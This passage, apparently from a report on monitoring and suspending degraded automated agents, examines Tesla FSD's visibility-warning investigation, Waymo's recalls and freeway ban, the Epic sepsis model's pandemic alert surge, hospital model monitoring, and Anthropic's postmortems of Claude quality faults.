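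That comparison overstates the effect of time on attention, because a longer session gives more chances for a lapse. If 11% of 12-minute sessions contain a lapse and the risk per minute never changes, about 35% of 45-minute sessions will contain one, as will about 66% of sessions lasting nearly two hours. So part of the difference, and possibly all of it, could arise without any decline in attention. Either way, a limit of 16 hours, or even 8, would be far too long for this kind of work, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on keeping watch is a better guide.

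Waymo responded by working towards cars that don't rely on a human driver. For the people who still supervise tests, Favaro and colleagues describe 20 countermeasures under five headings: continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time checks of vigilance, supplemental engagement, and adaptive scheduling. The tools include fatigue surveys, a driver-monitoring system, drowsiness ratings by observers, and an interactive task in the car. Combining them makes sense because, as Favaro and colleagues note, vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy. The framework borrows from aviation, rail, trucking and the nuclear and chemical industries. However, it is the company's own account, and the support it cites is years of operation rather than a controlled comparison of crashes or missed takeovers with and without the programme.

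A task that keeps the driver alert can also distract them. According to the framework, drowsy drivers look for stimulation and then miss what is on the road. At 30 m/s, a driver who looks away for three seconds to answer a quiz travels 90 metres without watching the road. A spoken question would let the driver keep watching the road, though they would still have to think about the answer.

The two safeguards are not independent, because a car that has driven perfectly for an hour gives its driver little to do. Suppose the car needs help once in 1,000 hours and its driver is inattentive 5% of the time. If the two were unrelated, the car would need help from an inattentive driver once in 20,000 hours. If the requests for help come at the end of long uneventful stretches, when the driver is inattentive 30% of the time, this happens about once in 3,300 hours. Making the car more reliable reduces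 the number of requests, but may also make the driver less ready for the next one.

When the driver-monitoring system shows that the driver is falling asleep, the company has to decide what to do with the car as well as the driver. The car may be working normally, but a test that relied on an alert driver no longer has a fallback. The safest course is to end the test and either stop the car somewhere suitable or have another driver take over, unless the company has already shown that this version can complete the trip unsupervised. The tired driver shouldn't switch off the automation and drive back to the depot.

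## Road vehicles in service: missed warnings, mass stops and bans

Waymo trains and monitors the people who supervise its test cars. Many more people supervise driving software in their own cars, where no employer checks that they are alert. They need the car to warn them when its cameras can no longer see well enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, is examining whether Tesla's cars give that warning in time.

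### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. It senses the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and alert the driver.

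NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. The agency moved the case to a second stage in March 2026. The notice for that stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), described the defect more narrowly, as a failure of the monitor to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The number of vehicles under investigation rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

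The case now covers nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or raised the alert only just before impact. In several of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. This looks like a common-cause failure. If the monitor estimates visibility from the same cameras FSD uses to drive, sun glare can disable both.

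The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the update, if installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which doesn't mean it would have prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it was concerned about both the original and updated monitors.

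In April 2025, Tesla told investors that its software could now directly count the photons reaching the camera, and that this eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Even if that is right, it would not help a camera see through dust or fog.

A driver who sees fog doesn't know how far the car's camera can see through it, and low sun may blind the camera while a driver with the visor down sees fairly well. This weakens what is probably Tesla's strongest defence, that the driver has to watch the road anyway and can see fog without being told. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks whether each of 15 public statements is accurate, including a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote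 that FSD can operate in all conditions. Drivers who believe that post have less reason to take over when they see fog.

### How the delay adds up

So far, detection delay has been treated as a single figure, but a driver also has to wait for the car to act on what it has detected. In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to report the delay as separate intervals for each condition and level of severity. This table uses invented times for a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

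| Interval that NHTSA asks for | Invented time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view until the system recognises it | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| From recognition until the decision to stay engaged or disengage | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| From recognition until the alert | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| From the alert until FSD disengages | 2.0 s | 60 m |

The decision and the alert both follow recognition, so those two intervals overlap. In this example, the alert comes after three seconds and FSD disengages after five. In the takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers responded 2.7 seconds after the alert on average. A driver who does the same here takes control after 5.7 seconds, so nobody controls the car for 0.7 seconds, unless it slows down by itself. By the time the driver takes control, the car has travelled 171 metres and needs another 75 to stop on a dry road.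 NHTSA therefore also asks what the car does with its brakes and steering at or before disengagement.

Lengthening the last interval would close that gap, but it would also leave a degraded agent driving for longer. Faster recognition doesn't have this drawback, and cutting the first interval from two seconds to half a second would reduce the distance travelled by 45 metres.

The first interval depends on the type of obscurity. A fog bank may be visible from a distance, so the monitor can start working before the fog affects the camera. Glare can degrade the camera suddenly when a car leaves a tunnel or rounds a bend. A faster alert would not help with conditions that never trigger recognition, and NHTSA asks Tesla to list any such conditions separately.

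The form of the alert affects how quickly the driver responds. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see the reasons and any safety tests. Based on the few takeover studies that tested it, removing the sound could delay the driver's response by about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 42 metres.

Tesla may have made the monitor less sensitive because it was going off too often and annoying drivers. NHTSA asks for a description of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, with counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. If the monitor did become less sensitive, those counts should show how many more real cases it missed.

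NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would show how fast FSD can safely drive in each condition, whether or not the alert works.

Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, and late or incomplete answers could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day. No public reply or final decision seems to have followed by late November. The investigation has not established that the monitor is defective, and its opening did not restrict the use of FSD.

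### Stops that caused new problems

An agent that detects a problem can still respond to it badly. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is a normal way to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

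Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the dragging happened because the software mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull the car out of traffic. That makes sense after a minor side impact, but the safest response here was to stay still. The car had working brakes and had already stopped, so a rule against moving again until someone had checked around and under it would have been enough, even if the software could not identify exactly what the car had hit.

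California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled its software to change how the cars behaved after a collision.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge in requests created a backlog that left some of them waiting in streets that were already congested.

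Waymo confirms that the backlog caused delays that added to congestion, but how much they added is less certain. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights, but it has an interest in that conclusion. It also does not say how many requests the cars made or how long they waited. If they asked for help at 1% of those 7,000 junctions, only 70 cars had to wait, but at 20% it would be 1,400.

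The confirmation check dated from Waymo's early deployment, when there were fewer cars to ask for help. A car that waits a minute for an answer causes little harm on an ordinary day, which may be why nobody had removed the check. Waymo responded by telling the cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. To judge the change, an operator would need to know how often people had answered "no" to these requests, because if they almost never did, the check mostly just delayed the cars.

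During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Sending them all at once would have put hundreds of empty cars on the same few streets.

More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The stops probably had a shared cause. If 1,000 cars each broke down independently once in 100 days, about ten would stop on an average day, and the chance of 100 stopping on the same day would be practically zero. The number of cars is not enough to tell whether the cause was a server, a network, an update or something else, and each would need a different remedy. For example, a second network connection would protect against a lost signal but not against a faulty update.

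China paused new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan incident. Such a pause limits how many more vehicles a single fault can stop, but cars already in service remain exposed to the fault until the company finds and removes its cause.

### Waymo's restrictions for floods and roadworks

Waymo went through a full cycle of restriction, repair, return and renewed restriction in 2026. It began with two separate problems in April.

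On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which records Waymo's filing, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. Its perception had worked, so a better monitor would not have helped. Slowing down was the wrong response because even a slow car can lose control in deep water. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the flood in San Antonio, Texas.

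Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company later recalled 3,791 vehicles and treated this restriction as an interim remedy while it developed a permanent one. Waymo can change the software and the permitted conditions remotely, so a recall of this kind doesn't require the cars to go back to a factory.

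The other problem was roadworks on freeways. On 11 April, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's Field Safety Committee then restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures.

Both restrictions were narrow, and neither was enough. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the underlying causes. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had also just suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into floods.

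A narrow restriction keeps more of the service running, but it works only if the operator can predict where the dangerous condition will occur. Waymo had to know which roads would flood and which lanes would close. Weather forecasts give a rough idea of where flooding will occur, and road agencies publish many planned closures, but a drain can block without warning and a crew can move its cones. When the predictions failed, Waymo had to exclude whole cities or every freeway.

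Elliot Slade, a Waymo passenger, told CBS News that in May his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area. A passenger in a driverless car can't take over as a Tesla driver can, so the car or Waymo's staff must detect such failures and respond to them.

### Whether this was temporary degradation

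The roadworks problem looks more like a lasting gap in ability than temporary degradation. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so a single bad update in spring 2026 is an unlikely explanation. Waymo said the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Neither cause goes away with time, so a pause could help only by keeping the cars away from freeway roadworks while engineers changed the software.

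Floods are closer to the earlier case of the model that fails only in fog. An operator that lifts a flood restriction because the weather is dry has no new evidence that its cars can handle floods.

The distinction affects what the company has to show before the cars return. After a temporary degradation, such as a cart's obscured lens that is now clear, the operator has to show that the cart has recovered its earlier performance, and its earlier record is useful evidence. Waymo had to show that its cars could handle freeway roadworks better than before, since their earlier record was evidence of the problem.

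### The July return

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles. It began installing an update on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. Passengers could take freeway rides again from 29 July, first in Phoenix. The company therefore had about a month to try out the repair on freeways before carrying passengers there, similar to the stages of restricted work suggested earlier for a repaired cart.

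The amended roadworks recall, filed on 2 July and published by NHTSA, lists Waymo's changes. The cars are meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably and prioritise them over other hazards. If they detect that they may be in one, they are meant to slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff give more help to cars that enter a zone.

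These measures partly depend on one another. Slowing down and responding to police both start when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so neither helps if it misses the zone. Advance information about closures is more independent because it doesn't rely on the camera, but it covers only reported closures.

Waymo published very little evidence that the changes worked. The recall filing contains no test results. Company officials told the Arizona press that the cars had gone through software upgrades, simulation and testing, but *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* gives no figures. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) adds only that the update included "advanced scene recognition" and changes to routing. Waymo may have had good unpublished results, but outsiders could not check them.

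In May, Waymo said its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. If they did so 10,000 times a day for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the 13 entries listed in the recall amount to about one in 29,000 encounters. By the 3/*r* rule, showing that the entry rate had fallen below that level would take about 88,000 encounters without an entry, or about nine days of normal service.

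This estimate is far too favourable to a quick return. Most of those encounters were probably on city streets, where a closed lane looks different and traffic is slower. A car that can't use freeways also provides no data on freeway closures. The 13 entries were not independent, because they happened on only three dates. Cars with the same software that encounter the same row of cones are likely to make the same mistake, so the seven entries on 18 May are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

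The company could get better evidence by building closures on a test track and varying the signs, cones, lighting and other traffic. Suppose the fleet encounters 1,000 freeway closures a night. If it fails at one in 1,000, a vehicle will enter a closure once a night on average, so the company has to show that the failure rate is well below that. Even showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 different closures without an error. That is impractical on a test track but feasible in simulation, if the simulated closures resemble real ones and include kinds the engineers didn't expect.

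### California's order of 11 November

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo from operating or testing them on California freeways. The DMV found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

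Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its other markets the same day to evaluate its performance, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. The wider pause makes sense because the cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin run the same kind of software and would have the same difficulty recognising a row of cones. The company kept its service on city streets and continued testing on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

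In May, Waymo restricted its cars one day after the Bay Area entries, before any regulator ordered it to. In November, six days passed between the Burlingame entries and the restriction, and Waymo's own pause took effect the same day as the state's order. The company may have been investigating during those six days, but its cars could still have encountered more closures.

In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV emphasizes that incidents recurred in November despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The department will lift the ban when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The reported conditions don't specify how many tests Waymo must run or what failure rate it must reach. Such broad conditions let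 the department ask for whatever turns out to matter, but make it harder for Waymo to know when it has done enough.

Waymo replied that the entries on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and told Motor1 that they were "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The absence of injuries is fairly weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a 5% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 44% chance that 16 entries injured no one. The claim that the incidents were isolated is harder to accept, because cars in two states had driven into construction zones on four dates in seven months.

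It is less clear whether the June update had any effect. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and the entries listed in its recall happened on three dates in the roughly six months before the May pause. At that rate, about two more dates would be expected between 25 June and 5 November, with a 37% chance of one or none. The single known date is therefore consistent with the update having had no effect or having halved the rate. The result looks somewhat better because Waymo expanded its freeway service over the summer, but some entries may never have become public.

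On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving, and the company was still working on the remedy. The other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo car that had obeyed an officer's signals before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car needed to treat the last signal as out of date once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had finished installing the update for this recall by 6 November.

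In late 2025, Waymo updated about 3,000 cars after some had passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had installed the update. NHTSA is investigating whether the update failed. This and the freeway case give operators and regulators good reason to treat an installed update as a repair that still needs testing.

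### What crash rates can and cannot show

Waymo points to its overall safety record, claiming, according to Potter, 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, but cautioned that differences in reporting make such comparisons difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the company's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

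A vehicle can be safe on average but seriously dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose a robotaxi has 95% fewer serious crashes per mile than a human driver on ordinary roads, but 20 times as many in freeway construction zones, which make up one mile in 1,000 of its driving. Its overall crash rate would be 93% lower than the human driver's. Passengers would hardly notice the difference, but people working in those zones would face a much greater risk. Waymo's overall figures and the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard can therefore both be right.

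The average still matters when deciding how much to restrict. A passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may take a slower one on city streets or hire a human driver who uses the freeway. If human drivers crash more often there, banning robotaxis protects road workers but exposes some passengers and other drivers to more risk. The switching inequality applies here, with the human driver as the fallback, but using it would require freeway crash rates for both robotaxis and human drivers, with construction zones counted separately. Keeping robotaxis off only the freeways with roadworks would avoid most of the added risk, but Waymo's narrow restriction in April was followed by seven more entries.

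A more basic limitation of incident reports is that they record the times when a monitor or restriction failed and usually leave out the times when it worked. The reports of the nine Tesla crashes would look the same whether the monitor had warned the driver in time in 81 of 90 dangerous episodes (90%), 8,991 of 9,000 (99.9%) or none of nine (0%).

Even the number of failures is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A fleet owner such as Waymo can probably find incidents more easily because it owns every car and collects its data. But outsiders often first learn of an incident from a passenger's or bystander's video, and a car that enters an empty road closure at 3 a.m. may go unnoticed.

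Tesla's answers to NHTSA's letter would fill part of this gap. The agency asked for the miles driven with FSD each month and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, from which it could calculate how often the monitor detects poor visibility. It still could not count the crashes the alerts prevented, because many drivers would have slowed down in the fog without an alert, and many others would have met no obstacle.

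To estimate that number, a company could take a random sample of episodes in which the monitor intervened and simulate what would have happened without the intervention. The results would depend on assumptions about how quickly the driver and other road users would have reacted, so the company should publish a range. It would also have to choose the sample before looking at the outcomes, so that it could not pick the most dramatic rescues and leave out the many times the car stopped unnecessarily.

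## Degraded models in hospitals, plants and online services

When a hospital's prediction model begins to misjudge patients, staff may not notice for months. Its errors are usually less visible than those of a robotaxi, which bystanders can film driving into a closed lane. Language models that companies use over the internet can also decline unnoticed. People tend to discover the problem through complaints or a routine check, and they can then switch the model off more easily if someone can do the work without it.

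### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours, and the university's hospital raises an alert at 6. If the score were accurate, about 94 in 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in that time, so nurses would have seen many false alarms even before the pandemic.

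In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert counted per patient per day.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
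|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but this explains only part of the change. Even if the missing patients had never set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both.

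The evidence that the model got worse is mostly clinical judgement. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the shutdown to spurious alerts, which arose because COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis found in the training data. But Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, is an author of both papers.

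The committee didn't need to settle the matter before acting, because even correct alerts are of little use if nurses can't respond to them all. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

Nurses detected the problem, but counting alerts might have revealed it about a week earlier. At a rate of 9%, a hospital with 500 patients would have 45 alerts a day, and chance would typically move that by six or seven, or somewhat more because patients stay for several days. At 15%, the rate the 24 hospitals reached two weeks after the first case, it would have 75. A rise in alerts could come from sicker patients or a worse model, and a doctor would have to review a sample of the alerts to tell which.

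The fallback was ordinary care, in which nurses and doctors watch for sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that nobody had shown that early warning systems for sepsis reliably improve patients' outcomes, so the hospital probably lost little by pausing this one. In the switching inequality, the fallback was about as safe as the working model, and switching may even have saved staff time, because each alert took up a nurse's time. In that case, switching the alerts off would be worthwhile even if the model had not degraded.

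The model's normal performance was low. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* describes a test at an academic hospital in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all patients. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked them correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model had fully recovered from the effects of the pandemic, it would only have returned to that performance. Epic, the manufacturer, later replaced the model. A test in several hospitals found that the new version was better at distinguishing between patients, but its results differed greatly between institutions.

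Much less is public about the alerts' return. In the university's account of the 24-hospital study, Singh spoke of the threshold of 6 in the present tense, which suggests that the alerts were back in use. Neither that account nor the two papers gives a date for the return or describes a test that the model had to pass first.

A hospital can test a suspended prediction model without risk to patients by running it silently, calculating scores but showing them to nobody. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, and it would work equally well before a hospital reinstates one. Silent running also gives clearer evidence than live use, because a doctor who sees a correct sepsis alert may treat the patient early and prevent the sepsis, which makes the alert look false.

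### Declines that nobody notices

People complain when a model sends too many alerts but may not notice when it sends too few. This happened at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia with a model that predicted which patients were likely to die so that doctors could discuss treatment with them. According to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, a routine check showed that the model's predictions had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, told the outlet that the model had failed hundreds of times to prompt these discussions, which might have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy.

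Doctors could not have noticed that a prompt was missing for a particular patient, because most patients never trigger one. A hospital has to look for such failures deliberately, and it may take a long time to find them. If a model predicts death within six months, for example, the hospital must wait six months to learn whether today's predictions were right. It can check sooner whether the inputs have changed or whether the model is flagging an unusually small share of patients.

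Many hospitals do little to monitor their models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a senior doctor at a large academic hospital recalled that they had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then began with yearly checks. With yearly checks, a decline that starts at a random time continues for an average of six months before anyone looks.

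Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust monitoring. This is probably not for lack of methods. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists several ways to detect drift in clinical models, including CUSUM, but finds only a few reports of working monitoring systems.

Stanford Health Care now uses one of the more complete monitoring frameworks, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*. It checks whether each system is running properly, is still accurate, and still benefits patients and staff. The third check matters for models like the sepsis model, which could work as designed and still not be worth the nurses' time. Each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes,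 and what that person should do. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring may be too expensive for hospitals with few resources.

Other hospitals often fail to name a responsible person. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, found no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They recommend a searchable list of every tool in use, with a named owner for each, and plans for pausing a tool in an emergency. Hospitals need the list because they can't suspend a model they don't know they have. Joyce and colleagues also want the team that oversees a tool to share as few members as possible with the team that introduced it, much as the nuclear rules bar people who approved a crew's extra hours from assessing its fatigue.

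*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends two thresholds, one for issuing a warning and one for stopping the model, and a new validation before the hospital reactivates it. The paper presents retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause, which is sensible because the fault may lie outside the model. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of a routine update to a hospital's record system that changes the definition of a variable. Retraining the model on the altered data might hide the mistake without correcting it.

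Stop thresholds are hard to set when a healthy model's results vary. The October 2026 review describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model that scored about 0.70 over 19 weeks on the ranking measure used for the sepsis model. Its score ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. A stop threshold of 0.68 would have suspended it in its worst weeks, although its performance held up over the whole period. The hospital could require low results to persist before suspending a model, as CUSUM does, but it would then take longer to respond to a real decline.

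### Quality faults in Claude

A hospital can at least inspect its own records, but a company that uses a language model over the internet can't see what happens on the provider's servers between sending a request and getting an answer.

Claude is a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic. Other companies' software uses Claude through an API, either directly or through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run the models. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes that made its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products worse.

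| What changed | Effect | Began | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from one model, Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | Fix released on 4 September; fully installed by 18 September |
| Wrong server settings | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |
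| Lower default reasoning effort | Faster but less capable answers | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Instructions limited the length of answers | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

The first fault lasted a month before Anthropic released a fix. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent. A routine change on 29 August to how it spread work between servers had made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, compared with 0.8% at the start.

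Routine tests missed the faults partly because the effect was small. If a model normally gets 80% on a 1,000-question test and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, eight questions are affected. Even if all eight answers are wrong, the score falls by less than one percentage point, while chance typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Anthropic also says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the final answer may be right even after a wrong step. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about.

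The compiler bug was especially hard to catch because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. A workaround had been hiding the bug since December 2024. Engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic dealt with the 2025 faults by correcting the routing and reversing the other changes. Its engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, because doing so had few drawbacks. The same reasoning lets a nuclear plant remove a worker whose fitness is merely questionable.

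The 2025 faults were accidents, but Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort in March 2026. Some users had been waiting so long for answers that the program seemed frozen, and the company's tests showed only a slight loss of ability. Many users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it after about five weeks. The faster setting might still have been better for a machine that needs a command within half a second, so no single setting suits all of a provider's customers.

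The bug that deleted earlier reasoning went undetected in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the staff's sessions. The limit on the length of answers also passed weeks of internal tests. One test in a wider set run after the complaints showed a 3% drop.

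All of this comes from the company's own accounts, which no outsider has confirmed. They are unusually detailed, but they can't show how many harmful answers the faults caused, or whether other faults went unnoticed.

### Equipment that depends on a remote model

An agent that controls equipment through a remote model can become less reliable even when its operator changes nothing. Suppose each warehouse cart sends its camera images and task list to a provider, which returns a route. If the routes get worse while the carts, their software and the building stay the same, the operator can't find the cause in its own change log. The operator also can't replay an accident on last week's version of the model if only the provider has a copy.

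Asking the provider for a fixed model version helps only if the model itself changes. In 2025, the faults were in the servers and software that ran the models, so a customer who had asked for the same version throughout would still have received worse answers.

Declines of this kind can also affect some users more than others. In August 2025, a Claude user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, because the routing was "sticky". If carts' requests were assigned to servers in the same way, one cart might get bad routes all afternoon while the cart beside it got good ones, and a technician would probably suspect a fault in the cart.

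The bug of March 2026 would matter most for an agent that works with long pauses. Suppose an agent closes an aisle because of a spill and then sits idle over lunch. If it loses the record of the reason for the closure, it may reopen the aisle while the floor is still wet. The operator can guard against this by keeping the list of closed aisles in ordinary software, where a person has to clear each entry.

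The operator can watch for such changes by sending the provider the same test tasks throughout the day, using the same route as real tasks. Suppose the carts' software sends one test a minute, a healthy model fails 1% of them, and half of all misrouted requests fail. At the worst hour of August 2025, the failure rate would have been about 9%, and a CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 6.9 would have detected the change after about an hour. At the initial 0.8% misrouting, the failure rate would have been only 1.4%, and detection would have taken about 9,600 tests, or nearly a week. Sticky routing might also send the tests to healthy servers while a cart's requests go to faulty ones, so the operator still needs to monitor each cart's results.

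A format check on the cart can immediately reject answers that contain stray characters or broken code. It would not catch a well-formed route through a wall, so the cart also needs a Simplex-type fallback controller that does not use the remote model.

A second route to the model can also be a useful fallback. The second and third faults of 2025 did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, and misrouting there was much rarer, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. The changes of 2026 did not affect software that called the API directly. But nobody could have known in advance which route would be unaffected, and a fault in the model itself would affect them all. A model from a different provider is more independent, but its commands may differ in format or meaning, so the operator has to test the carts with it before an emergency.

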